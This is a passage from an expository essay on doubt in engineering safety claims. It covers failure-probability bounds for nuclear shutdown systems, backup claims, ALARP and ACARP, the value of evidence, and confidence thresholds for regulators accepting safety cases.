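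For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*) must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety report was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument.

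That conclusion depends heavily on a number that they admit nobody knows how to estimate. A physicist who thought the chance of disaster given a flaw was one in a million would get an expected loss of 0.65 deaths, well within the limit. So the calculation shows which number the LHC's defenders needed to justify, not that the LHC was too dangerous to run. The probability of disaster given by the safety argument itself hardly matters. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. If the argument has even a one in a trillion chance of being wrong, changing that figure to 10⁻³⁰ would make no practical difference.

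Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, for risks in general, doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than claimed. But when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, the true figure could be much higher but only very slightly lower. They also apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate should stand, the combined probability is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times that estimate.

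Ord and colleagues argue that adding an independent argument makes it less likely that all the arguments have failed, even though the new one may be flawed too. The LHC's safety analysis combined three arguments. The first was that any black holes would quickly decay. The second was that any stable ones could not lose their electric charge, so cosmic rays would reveal any danger. If both of these failed, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would still show that dangerous black holes do not form in such collisions.

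### The average over possible values

For a shutdown system, the division into a true claim and a false claim is crude, because the pfd could have many different values. Suppose an assessor gives a 70% chance that the pfd is 1 in 10,000, a 25% chance that it is 1 in 1,000 and a 5% chance that it is 1 in 50. The chance of failure on the next demand is

0.70 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00132

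The assessor doesn't know the pfd, so the chance of failure on the next demand is the mean of the possible pfds, each weighted by its probability. In this example the mean is above 1 in 1,000, even though the assessor is 95% sure that the pfd is no worse than that.

For a continuous spread of beliefs, a sum over many small steps becomes an integral. If *f*(*p*) describes how the assessor's belief is spread over the possible values *p* of the pfd, then

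P(failure on the next demand) = ∫ *p* *f*(*p*) d*p*, from 0 to 1

This integral is the mean of the distribution. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, used failures of nuclear power plants to argue that logical consistency requires using the mean here, rather than the most likely value or the median. Multiplying the mean by the harm from one failure gives the expected loss on the next demand, provided that the harm doesn't depend on the pfd.

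A regulator may still want more than the mean. A system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 100 has the same mean pfd, and so the same chance of failing on the next demand, as a system with a 1% chance of always failing and a 99% chance of never failing. But if that demand succeeded, we would know that the second system never fails, while the first would still have a 1 in 100 chance of failing on the one after. For the same reason, the mean isn't enough to calculate the chance of surviving many demands over a system's lifetime. A regulator that wants to limit how many bad systems it approves might also prefer a high percentile of the distribution.

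Even a small chance of a high pfd can raise the mean a lot. Bloomfield and colleagues examined this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the pfd follows a bell curve. This shape is plausible because a pfd can't fall below zero, but an assessor may think it could be far above its most likely value. They kept the most likely pfd at 0.003, near the middle of the SIL 2 band, and varied the spread. The mean was 0.004 when the spread was narrow, but a wider spread raised it to 0.01, the boundary with SIL 1.

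At that boundary the assessor is about 67% confident that the system is SIL 2 or better, and 99.9% confident that it is SIL 1 or better. If confidence in SIL 2 falls below 67%, the mean moves into the SIL 1 band, even though the most likely value is still in SIL 2. An assessor who reports the most likely band would therefore overstate the system's reliability.

The ratio of the mean to the most likely value depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the pfd's natural logarithm. The mean is 10^(0.65σ²) times the most likely value, or about ten times when σ is 1.2. Bloomfield and colleagues repeated some of the work with the gamma, a different skewed distribution, and found little change. But the 67% threshold is specific to their example. If the most likely pfd is 0.001 instead, the crossing point in the lognormal model is about 73%.

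An experiment with 12 experts tested whether real judgements are this lopsided. The experts assessed a safety function from a public case study by a European nuclear research project. Excluding the three doubters, the group was about 90% confident in SIL 2 or better, yet its mean pfd was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. A lognormal distribution with its peak at 0.003 and 90% confidence in SIL 2 would have a mean of about 0.005. The experts' distribution may have had a longer tail, or its most likely value may have been above 0.003.

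The experiment is too small to show how experts in general distribute their doubt. It covered only one system, and there was no true pfd to compare the answers with. It does make a lopsided distribution more plausible, which is all Bloomfield and colleagues used it for.

### The worst case behind one statement

Most assessors cannot draw a whole distribution and may be willing to make only one statement, such as "I am 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000". Bloomfield and colleagues asked how high the chance of failure could be for someone who believes this and will commit to nothing else.

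Let *y* be the claimed limit on the pfd and *x* the doubt, so that the assessor's confidence in the claim is 1 − *x*. The worst case follows in three steps:

1. A share 1 − *x* of the assessor's belief lies somewhere between 0 and *y*. The most pessimistic place to put all of it is at *y*.
2. The remaining share *x* lies somewhere between *y* and 1. The most pessimistic place for this is at 1, where the system always fails.
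3. The mean is then (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1, which equals *x* + *y* − *xy*.

No distribution that fits the statement can have a higher mean, so the chance of failure on the next demand is at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. For the assessor who is 99% sure of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001, or about 0.0101. That is about a hundred times the claimed pfd and ten times the limit for a plant that needs 1 in 1,000.

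The product *xy* is usually too small to matter, so the bound is close to the doubt plus the claimed chance of failure. An assessor who makes only one such statement cannot use it to show that the chance of failure is below the doubt.

Bloomfield and colleagues had seen engineers in real safety cases use a shortcut that this result puts to the test. An engineer who needs to claim 1 in 1,000 gathers enough evidence to be highly confident of 1 in 10,000, and then treats the weaker claim as certain. The wider safety case for the plant can then include 1 in 1,000 as if it were a known figure. To find out how much confidence the shortcut requires, set *x* + *y* − *xy* equal to 0.001:

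| Claim about the pfd | Largest permissible doubt | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 0.0009 | 99.91% |
| Exactly zero | 0.001 | 99.9% |

An assessor who claims 1 in 10,000 therefore needs 99.91% confidence to support a requirement of 1 in 1,000. Even a claim that the system is perfect requires 99.9% confidence. The shortcut is valid, but it requires far more confidence than people usually mean by "highly confident". For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the assessor would need over 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that any real expert would claim that much or that anyone would believe it.

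Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, returned to the same shortcut with a bigger margin. In their example, an engineer is 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 100,000 and concludes that 1 in 1,000 is safe to assume. The bound is still 0.01001, about ten times the engineer's figure, because the margin doesn't reduce the 1% doubt.

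They also considered an assessor who gives probability α to the software having no faults, which lowers the bound to *x* + *y* − *xy* − α*y*. With 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005, a 90% belief that the software is faultless lowers the bound only from 0.010495 to 0.010045, because nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the pfd is higher. Bishop and colleagues concluded that the bound is too conservative to be useful when it relies only on an assessor's initial beliefs. It becomes much more useful once the system has a record of operating without failures.

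### Whether certain failure is too pessimistic

Many engineers would object to the second step of the derivation, which treats a system that misses its target as certain to fail on demand. If a tested shutdown system misses its target pfd of 1 in 10,000, its actual pfd is more likely to be 1 in 2,000 than 1.

Part of the answer is that the bound is a ceiling, not an estimate. In their workshop slides *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023) take a system with a claimed accident probability of one in a million per mission and 90% confidence in the claim. They put the risk of the next mission between about zero and about 0.1. Similarly, a bound of 0.0101 means that the assessor's one statement isn't enough to rule out the shutdown system failing once in 99 demands, not that it will fail that often. A regulator could reasonably ask for more information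 without concluding that the system is dangerous.

An assessor with a good reason to exclude certain failure can also use a lower figure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, write *q*_L for the claimed limit, *p*_L for the confidence in it and *q*_H for the highest pfd that the assessor considers possible if the claim is false. The bound becomes

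*p*_L × *q*_L + (1 − *p*_L) × *q*_H

When *q*_H is 1, this is the same as *x* + *y* − *xy*. A lower *q*_H can reduce the bound greatly. If the assessor of the shutdown system is 99% sure of 1 in 10,000 and certain that the pfd is no worse than 1 in 12, the bound is just under 0.001. The assessor then needs only 99% confidence to meet the requirement, instead of 99.91%. If the worst possible pfd is 1 in 100, the bound falls to about 0.0002.

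The objection is right that assuming certain failure when the claim is false can be much too pessimistic, and that this assumption alone can decide whether a system meets its target. But doubt can still matter under milder assumptions. Bishop and colleagues give an example with 99% confidence in a pfd of 1 in a billion, and a pfd of at most 1 in 1,000 if that claim is false. The bound on the expected pfd is then about 1 in 100,000, which is still 10,000 times the claimed figure.

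The lower value of *q*_H is hard to justify. Bloomfield and colleagues mention an assessor who is sure that any error is at most a factor of 100, but note that such assumptions are harder to defend. The right value depends on what could make the claim false. A pfd of 1 is far too high if testers missed a rare combination of readings, but correct if the output may be connected to the wrong terminals, as at plant B. An assessor who can't list all the ways a claim might be false has little basis for a firm upper limit.

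Rushby describes how industries have gone to opposite extremes on this. Early nuclear regulators seem to have presumed that protection software was faulty, and relied on extensive random testing to show that its faults would rarely cause a failure. American guidance for airliners seems to be based on the presumption that a faulty system will fail, so the case for safety depends entirely on confidence that the system has no faults. The probability given in the guidance for the most severe failures is about one in a billion per flight hour. Taken literally, this would require 99.9999999% confidence that the system has no faults, which Rushby calls completely implausible.

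Past experience could help estimate both the size of the doubt and the value of *q*_H. Bishop and colleagues think that when carefully demonstrated safety claims are wrong, they are usually not dangerously wrong, though the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima were exceptions. They suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims in each industry have failed, and how badly. Such records would be better evidence than an assessor's intuition, but a novel system would have few close predecessors, and a short record could easily contain none of the worst cases.

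Regulators and operators usually treat an accepted claim as true. In the talk that accompanied their 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues suggested that this is partly because doing so is simpler and partly because of commercial and political pressure. They added that people will accept "safe" as meaning a low probability of accidents, but feel uneasy when that probability is uncertain.

### Backup claims

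An assessor can support a second, weaker claim instead of assuming that the system can't be very bad. Strigini (2025) discusses this in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, slides for a June 2025 workshop of IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group of researchers on dependable computing. Strigini observes that safety analyses often contain material that would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. An engineer who claims an accident probability of 1 in 10 million, for example, may also have facts that would support 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim were wrong. Strigini argues that regulators are right to like seeing such material.

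He illustrates the problem with invented figures for airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000, virtually all of it from the bad 10%. If engineers could show that even the bad models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

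For the shutdown system, suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 and 99.99% sure that it is below 1 in 100. The worst case comes from the same procedure as before. The assessor's belief now falls into three ranges, and all the belief in each range goes to the highest pfd in that range:

| Range of the pfd | Share of belief | Worst pfd in the range | Contribution to the bound |
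|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.000099 |
| Above 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The total is 0.000298, compared with 0.0101 without the backup claim. At a plant with one demand a year, where a failure would do £1 billion of harm, the ceiling on the expected loss falls from about £10 million a year to about £300,000. The system now also meets the 1 in 1,000 requirement, although the assessor is no more confident in the main claim than before. To get the same bound from the main claim alone, the assessor would have to be about 99.98% sure of it.

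A confidence of 99.99% is less demanding than it sounds because the main claim already provides 99%. The assessor also needs to be 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 100 if the main claim is false. That is still demanding, because the backup claim has to hold despite whatever made the main claim false. About 920 random test demands without a failure would support 1 in 100 at the 99.99% level if the testing was sound. But if the main claim also relies on testing, a faulty oracle could undermine both claims. Evidence of a different kind would be better, such as regular trials in which operators watch the control rods drop.

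The result is still sensitive to small doubts about the backup claim. If the assessor is only 99.9% sure of that claim, the bound is about 0.0012, which is over eight times lower than without the claim but still slightly too high for the requirement. The assessor could then add a third claim, that the pfd is below 1 in 10, with even higher confidence. Bishop and colleagues recommend such chains of fallback claims, where each claim has its own probability of being true if the one before it is false. The arguments about black holes at the LHC had a similar structure.

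Backup claims help most when a system is new. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, found that evidence for even a modest level of safety can improve the bounds for early operation. After a long enough period without accidents, the operating record rules out the worst possibilities, and the backup adds little. A stronger main claim, by contrast, helps only in the long run. If engineers improve the main claim for the shutdown system from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million but leave the doubt at 1%, the bound for the next demand falls only from 0.0101 to 0.0100.

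## Whether reasonable practicability also demands more evidence

Supporting a backup claim costs money, as do random tests, independent reviews and mathematical proofs about software. ALARP can require an operator to buy a valve or a sensor, but it is less clear whether ALARP also requires buying evidence, because a test report does not by itself make a plant safer.

### ALARP and confidence compared

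An ALARP assessment compares a system with the safer versions that someone could build. The developer can stop adding safety measures once every remaining one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Confidence measures how well the evidence supports a claim about the system as it stands. If the requirement is 95% or 99% confidence, the developer can stop collecting evidence once the claim is that probable.

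Suppose the owner of a warehouse for a new type of battery has installed every proposed alarm, sprinkler and fire wall, except a few that would cost 50 times what they would save. The engineers' best estimate is one major fire in 10,000 years, and on that estimate the risk is ALARP. But the estimate comes from small experiments, and nobody knows how a full warehouse would burn, so the engineers can't rule out one major fire in 50 years. An inspector who checked only the list of safety measures would miss this uncertainty.

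In *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) draw the usual diagram of the ALARP regions with a band of uncertainty around the estimated risk. The top of the band can reach into the unacceptable region even when the estimate is tolerable. They write that this is why regulators often require a confidence argument alongside the risk argument.

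Conversely, a risk may not be ALARP even when the evidence is strong, as with the shutdown system that still needed a £20,000 sensor. For example, an old factory press has a simple switch that stops it whenever a worker opens the guard. The switch has worked on all of the last 200,000 occasions, so nobody could reasonably doubt that its pfd is below 1 in 1,000. If a second switch would cost £200 and avert £1,000 of expected harm, the risk is not ALARP until the owner fits it.

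### From Sizewell B to ACARP

British nuclear engineers disagreed about the value of extra evidence when they assessed the software in Sizewell B's protection system. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications*, a 1997 report by a study group of the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (published by HSE in 1998), describes the disagreement. The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software was reliable enough for a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000, based on the quality of the development process, analysis of the finished product and some testing. Others wanted further tests with simulated demands in realistic proportions, which would have measured the pfd directly. They wanted these tests to increase confidence in the 1 in 1,000 figure and did not expect them to justify a lower one.

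The study group found no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. It held that ALARP applied to achieving reliability but not to demonstrating it. The assessors had to judge how much demonstration was enough, and the operator and the regulator could negotiate over it.

Practice varied widely as a result. The buyer of the Sizewell B system put about as much effort into evaluating it as the supplier had put into developing it, while defence projects tried to keep independent assessment to a few percent of the development budget. The Advisory Committee also observed in its report that companies tend to adopt cheap safety provisions with little debate but are tempted to argue that ALARP doesn't require expensive ones. It asked for official guidance on how much confidence an adequate safety case needs.

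According to Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, it recommended that a second principle, ACARP, accompany ALARP. Under ACARP, the developer should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that the safety claim is true. When they restated the proposal in 2007, they reported that it had not yet been accepted.

Under ALARP, an operator can compare the price of a valve with the value of preventing the deaths it should avert. An operator deciding whether to test for another month also knows the price, but ACARP gives no value for the added confidence, so it is hard to say when more evidence stops being reasonable. The SCSC guidance points out that a developer could often go on producing additional evidence forever.

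The idea behind ACARP has since spread further than the term. Menon and colleagues discuss ACARP by name, but report no consensus on how confidence should enter an ALARP decision. The SCSC guidance includes ALARP but not ACARP in its list of abbreviations, yet it still calls for a separate confidence argument, in which the developer identifies gaps in the evidence and explains why the remaining ones are tolerable. Whether a gap is small enough to tolerate is again a matter of judgement.

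### The claim that confidence lowers risk

In 2007 Bloomfield and colleagues offered an argument that would give ACARP the missing value. It uses their lopsided distribution, whose most likely pfd is 0.003. Narrowing the spread of belief lowers the mean from 0.01 to 0.004, so an assessor who becomes more confident also expects fewer failures. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that ACARP is "a subset of ALARP", because ALARP already requires developers to reduce the failure rate where practicable.

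They noted that the argument requires a lopsided distribution, because narrowing a symmetrical one leaves the mean unchanged. Their model also keeps the most likely value at 0.003 as the spread narrows, an assumption they state but don't justify. Nobody can guarantee before a test that it will hold, because a bad result would move the whole distribution towards higher values.

A rule of probability called the law of total expectation sets a limit on what the assessor can expect from a test. For a test that a system either passes or fails, the rule is

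mean now = P(pass) × mean after a pass + P(fail) × mean after a failure

The same rule holds for tests with any number of possible results and for distributions of any shape. If a pass would lower the mean, a failure must raise it, and the two changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. An assessor who expected a test to lower the mean on average should lower it immediately, without waiting for the test.

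In the lopsided example, the rule means that the average result leaves the mean at 0.01. The mean of the narrow distribution is only a third higher than its most likely value. With a mean of 0.01, a distribution of that shape has a most likely value of 0.0075, so the assessor would be more certain, but the most likely value would be more than twice the original 0.003.

In an example from the SCSC guidance, a developer claims that a piece of software will always return a value, but nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The missing analysis is a blind spot. Doing it could support the claim or reveal a loop.

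Menon and colleagues, including Bloomfield, later wrote that greater confidence in an estimate "does not change the risk itself", though it can change how people perceive the risk. Their diagram shows only the favourable outcome, in which the new estimate is both narrower and lower than the old one.

### What an analysis is worth

Evidence reduces risk when it leads someone to do something different. Suppose an assessor gives a shutdown system a 95% chance of having a pfd of 0.0001 and a 5% chance of having a pfd of 0.1. The mean is

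0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0051

An available analysis would detect a bad system 90% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. A good system always passes, and a bad one passes 10% of the time, so the chance of a pass is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 95.5%. Of the systems that pass, only about 0.5% are bad. A pass therefore raises the assessor's confidence in the system from 95% to 99.5%, and lowers the mean to 0.00062. The full set of results is:

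| Result | Chance | Mean pfd if nobody acts | Mean pfd if the operator repairs a failed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95.5% | 0.00062 | 0.00062 |
| Fail | 4.5% | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Average over both | | 0.0051 | 0.0006 |

If nobody acts on the result, the average stays as it was before the analysis. If the operator repairs every system that fails the analysis, so that its pfd becomes 0.0001, the average falls to 0.0006, about an eighth of the original figure. The whole reduction comes from the 4.5% of cases in which the system fails the analysis and is repaired.

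The table also suggests why engineers might think that evidence itself lowers risk. The analysis lowers the mean more than 19 times out of 20. An engineer who repairs any system that fails will then submit a safety case full of passes. The failures that made the analysis worthwhile may appear only in old fault reports.

Consider a reactor with one demand a year, where a failed shutdown would cause £1 billion of harm. Doing the analysis and committing to a repair if it proves necessary reduces the expected loss from £5.1 million a year to £600,000. If the analysis costs £2 million and there is a 4.5% chance of needing a £10 million repair, the expected cost is £2.45 million. The benefit is £4.5 million in the first year alone, so the operator would have to pay for the analysis even under an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the operator intended to run the system unchanged whatever the result,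 spending £2 million on the analysis would not make the system safer.

The blog post *ALARP and software* (2007) objects that ALARP does not apply to rigorous testing, because testing only provides information about risk. It adds that even if engineers remove the faults they find, they can't know the benefit in advance because they can't predict what those faults will be.

The first objection is right about the test alone but leaves out the repair, which is as much a safety measure as a valve is. The second relies on a stricter standard than ALARP normally sets. An operator who buys a shut-off valve doesn't know whether it will ever prevent an accident either, and justifies the purchase by its expected benefit. The operator can estimate the expected benefit of an analysis without knowing which fault it would find, using the chance that the system is bad, the harm a bad system would do, and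 the chance that the analysis would detect the problem.

Those probabilities are hard to obtain for software. If the chance of a bad system is 0.5% instead of 5%, the analysis is worth £450,000 a year instead of £4.5 million. The Advisory Committee's report describes the costs and benefits of software engineering techniques as a long-standing problem and notes that a safety case often depends on differences of a factor of 10 or more. An operator may therefore be unable to show whether a costly analysis is worthwhile.

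Bloomfield and colleagues were still right that ALARP can require evidence, but the reason is that a possible result would change what the operator or the regulator does, which is not the reason they gave. Settling the Sizewell B argument on this basis would have meant asking how likely the extra tests were to reveal a problem and what would have happened next. If a bad result would have led to a repair or a refused licence, the tests had a value that could be weighed against their cost. That value would have been lower if the assessors were all confident, because they would have thought a bad result unlikely.

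### Evidence or a safer design

Evidence is worth less when a repair is difficult. At Darlington, a Canadian nuclear station, the design of the protection software made it infeasible to show that later changes were harmless, so nobody could approve a change. If an analysis had found a fault in the software, the operator could have shut down the reactor or added protection elsewhere, but could not have corrected the code.

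Sometimes it is better to spend the money on the design than on more evidence. In the example above, the operator could skip the analysis and install a simple hard-wired backup that fails on 1 demand in 10. If the backup fails independently of the software, the mean pfd for the two together is a tenth of 0.0051, or about 0.0005, which is slightly better than the 0.0006 from the analysis and repair. The assessor is still only 95% sure that the software is good, but this doubt matters much less with the backup in place. The SCSC guidance recommends a hardware backup when it is impractical to demonstrate that software is good enough.

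The calculation depends on the backup being independent, which is easier to believe when the backup is a few relays than when it is a second computer. The Advisory Committee's report says that claims of complete independence between two software systems are "not believable" when those claims are used to justify extremely high reliability.

A demand for evidence can also improve a design before anyone collects the evidence, because engineers who know they will have to demonstrate safety have a reason to build something simple. The study group found this approach in railway signalling, where small teams often produced conservative designs with only about 64 kilobytes of software in each module. The law of total expectation doesn't rule out this benefit, because the engineers have built a different system. An assessor who evaluates a test only after the design is finished will miss this benefit.

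### The chemical plant with a doubtful estimate

An operator may also have doubts about the figures in an ALARP calculation. At the chemical plant, the engineers' estimate of one accident in 10,000 years and a disproportion factor of 10 gave a ceiling of £540,000 on the price of the shut-off valve. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the engineers have misunderstood the chemistry and the true frequency is 1 in 100 a year. The expected frequency is then

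0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199

or about 1 in 5,000. The 1% doubt has doubled it. If the valve would still make the accident ten times rarer, its benefit and its ceiling double as well. The result is very different if the operator uses the worst case:

| Frequency in the calculation | Benefit of the valve | Ceiling on its price |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, 1 in 10,000 a year | £54,000 | £540,000 |
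| Expected value, about 1 in 5,000 a year | £107,000 | £1.07 million |
| Worst case, 1 in 100 a year | £5.4 million | £54 million |

The doubling depends on the valve working no matter which frequency is correct. If the misunderstood chemistry would also make the valve useless, the doubt adds nothing to the valve's value, and the operator should look for a measure that deals with the chemistry.

Resolving uncertainty about a risk may cost less than reducing the risk. Suppose the valve costs £800,000 and a £50,000 investigation would establish the true frequency. While the frequency is uncertain, the valve costs about 7 times its expected benefit, and the operator has to buy it. If the investigation confirms the best estimate, the ratio rises to about 15 and the operator can refuse. The investigation has only a 1% chance of showing that the plant needs the valve, so the expected cost of investigating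 first is £58,000, made up of £50,000 for the investigation and £8,000 for the 1% chance of buying the valve. This would secure about half the safety benefit of buying the valve immediately, for 7% of the cost.

Menon and colleagues suggest weighing the cost of confidence against the cost of risk reduction in this way. However, HSE's rule against choosing a cheaper, less protective option seems to favour the valve while the doubt remains. An operator who completed the investigation before comparing the options could avoid that conclusion, so whether the plant gets a valve could depend on which step comes first.

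### Expected values or a separate precaution

Menon and colleagues accept that an ALARP assessment might use either the expected risk or the worst case, and leave the choice to future research. For the valve, the choice changes the ceiling by a factor of 50. Using the worst case is more cautious, but it treats a 1% possibility as a certainty, and would treat a one-in-a-million possibility the same way. Someone can nearly always imagine a worse case, and an operator who had to spend up to the ceiling for each one would soon run out of money for likely dangers.

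An expected value weights each possibility by its probability. Using it can also change whether a risk is judged tolerable at all. For neighbours who are always within range of the accident, the original estimate of the risk was exactly at HSE's limit for the public, but the expected risk is twice that limit. For workers with the same exposure, the expected risk is still only a fifth of HSE's limit for workers.

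But another reviewer might replace the 1% with 0.1%, which would give a ceiling of about £590,000, or with 5%, which would give £3.2 million, and neither reviewer could easily prove the other wrong. Regulators have often avoided this problem by using fixed precautions that don't require anyone to state a probability. For example, when several channels of a British nuclear protection system run identical copies of the same software, the industry has not allowed a claimed pfd below 1 in 100,000, however good the calculated figure is. The study group wanted this practice to continue. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest lowering the claimed SIL by at least two levels if the argument rests on the quality of the development process.

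Such rules are easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but they are crude, because they treat a developer with excellent evidence the same as one with mediocre evidence. The limit of 1 in 100,000 can be read as a rough expected value that includes a permanent allowance for the chance that all the copies fail together. On that reading, a regulator could reasonably relax the limit for a developer who had shown that the allowance was too large.

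Regulators should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. HSE justifies gross disproportion partly by the imprecision of estimates. If the operator has already doubled the expected frequency because the estimate may be wrong, some of the justification for a factor of 10 no longer applies. The rest still applies because the law requires a bias towards safety, but nobody has worked out how much of the factor each part accounts for.

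Expected values are better where someone can defend even a rough probability, and a fixed precaution is a reasonable substitute where nobody can. Using the best estimate alone is worse than either, because it rewards an operator for not investigating. At the chemical plant, the spending ceiling for the valve would stay at £540,000 unless someone examined the chemistry. An investigation would have a 99% chance of leaving it there and a 1% chance of raising it to £54 million, which gives an average of £1.07 million. The operator could therefore halve its expected obligations by not investigating. If the regulator uses the expected frequency, the ceiling is already £1.07 million before the investigation, so the operator saves nothing on average by avoiding it.

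## How the cost of a wrong decision sets the confidence required

An operator can keep commissioning analyses, but eventually the regulator has to accept or reject the whole safety case. Confidence in the case can take any value between 0 and 1, so the regulator needs a threshold for accepting it. The right threshold depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

### The threshold

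Suppose that accepting a safety case brings a benefit *B* if the top claim is true and a loss *L* if it is false, and that rejecting it brings neither. If the regulator's confidence in the claim is *p*, the expected value of accepting is

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Accepting is better than rejecting when this is above zero, which means that *p* × (*L* + *B*) must be greater than *L*. The regulator should therefore accept only when

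*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

For a benefit of £10 million, the thresholds are:

| Loss if the claim is false | Confidence required | Largest permissible doubt |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| £100 million | 90.9% | 1 in 11 |
| £1 billion | 99.01% | 1 in 101 |
| £100 billion | 99.99% | 1 in 10,001 |

The permissible doubt depends only on the ratio of the loss, *L*, to the benefit, *B*. When the loss is much larger than the benefit, the permissible doubt is roughly *B* divided by *L*, so a loss ten times larger reduces it to about a tenth.

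The formula follows from the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected value, which Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). His example is a skater who is 80% confident that the ice on a lake will hold. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the threshold is 50% and the skater is confident enough to skate. If the soaking is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91% and the skater should stay on the shore. The skater has no option between skating and staying ashore, just as a regulator has none between approving and refusing a reactor's operation at full power.

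Jeffrey also notes that the criterion depends only on the difference in value between the two actions in each possible situation. This matters when rejection also causes harm. Suppose rejecting a new plant would keep an old one running, and the old one does £40 million of harm. If the new plant's safety claim is true, accepting it is better by £50 million instead of £10 million. If the claim is false and the new plant does £1 billion of harm, accepting it is worse by £960 million. The threshold therefore falls from 99% to about 95%.

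*L* is the expected loss if the claim is false, which may be far less than the harm from one accident. Suppose that plants B and C from the earlier comparison of reactors, where a failed shutdown does £1 billion of harm, each earn £10 million a year. The regulator should reject plant B, which has 99% confidence but an expected loss of £11 million a year, and accept plant C, which has only 90% confidence but an expected loss of £1.4 million a year. Even if the claim at plant C is false, the expected harm is £5 million a year, half of what the plant earns. By this calculation, plant C should run even if nobody believes its safety claim, which is a reason to check the calculation carefully.

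The formula assumes a single level of harm, but a claim can be slightly or disastrously false, so *L* has to be an average over the possibilities. It also assumes that the regulator must decide now rather than wait for more evidence. Suppose the benefit is £10 million, the loss is £1 billion and the regulator is 99.5% confident, which is enough to accept. A check that was certain to reveal a false claim would remove a 0.5% chance of losing £1 billion, so it would be worth up to £5 million. If the check and the delay together cost less than that, the regulator should wait. At 98% confidence, the regulator should reject the claim under the formula, but the same check would be worth up to £9.8 million, because there is a 98% chance that it would allow the plant to open and bring the £10 million benefit.

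### The assessor and the decision-maker

To put a figure on *L*, someone has to judge how bad a death or an evacuated town is. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot leave such judgements to other people, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

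Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had asked the question in that form. He thought that scientists who ignore these judgements still make them, but haphazardly. Statisticians, for example, commonly use significance levels of 5% or 1% by convention. Anyone who applies the same 5% level to the drug and the belt buckles has treated the two mistakes as equally serious, perhaps without noticing. Philosophers now call Rudner's reasoning the argument from inductive risk, as Henschen does in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*.

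Jeffrey replied that a hypothesis doesn't determine what people will do with it. In his example, a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A physician is deciding whether to give the vaccine to children, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who either accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe will mislead one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because the vet would then have to throw away a vaccine that was good enough. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let the physician and the vet decide what to do with it.

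Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of probability, it would be hard to follow in practice, and it did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without giving a degree of confidence in them.

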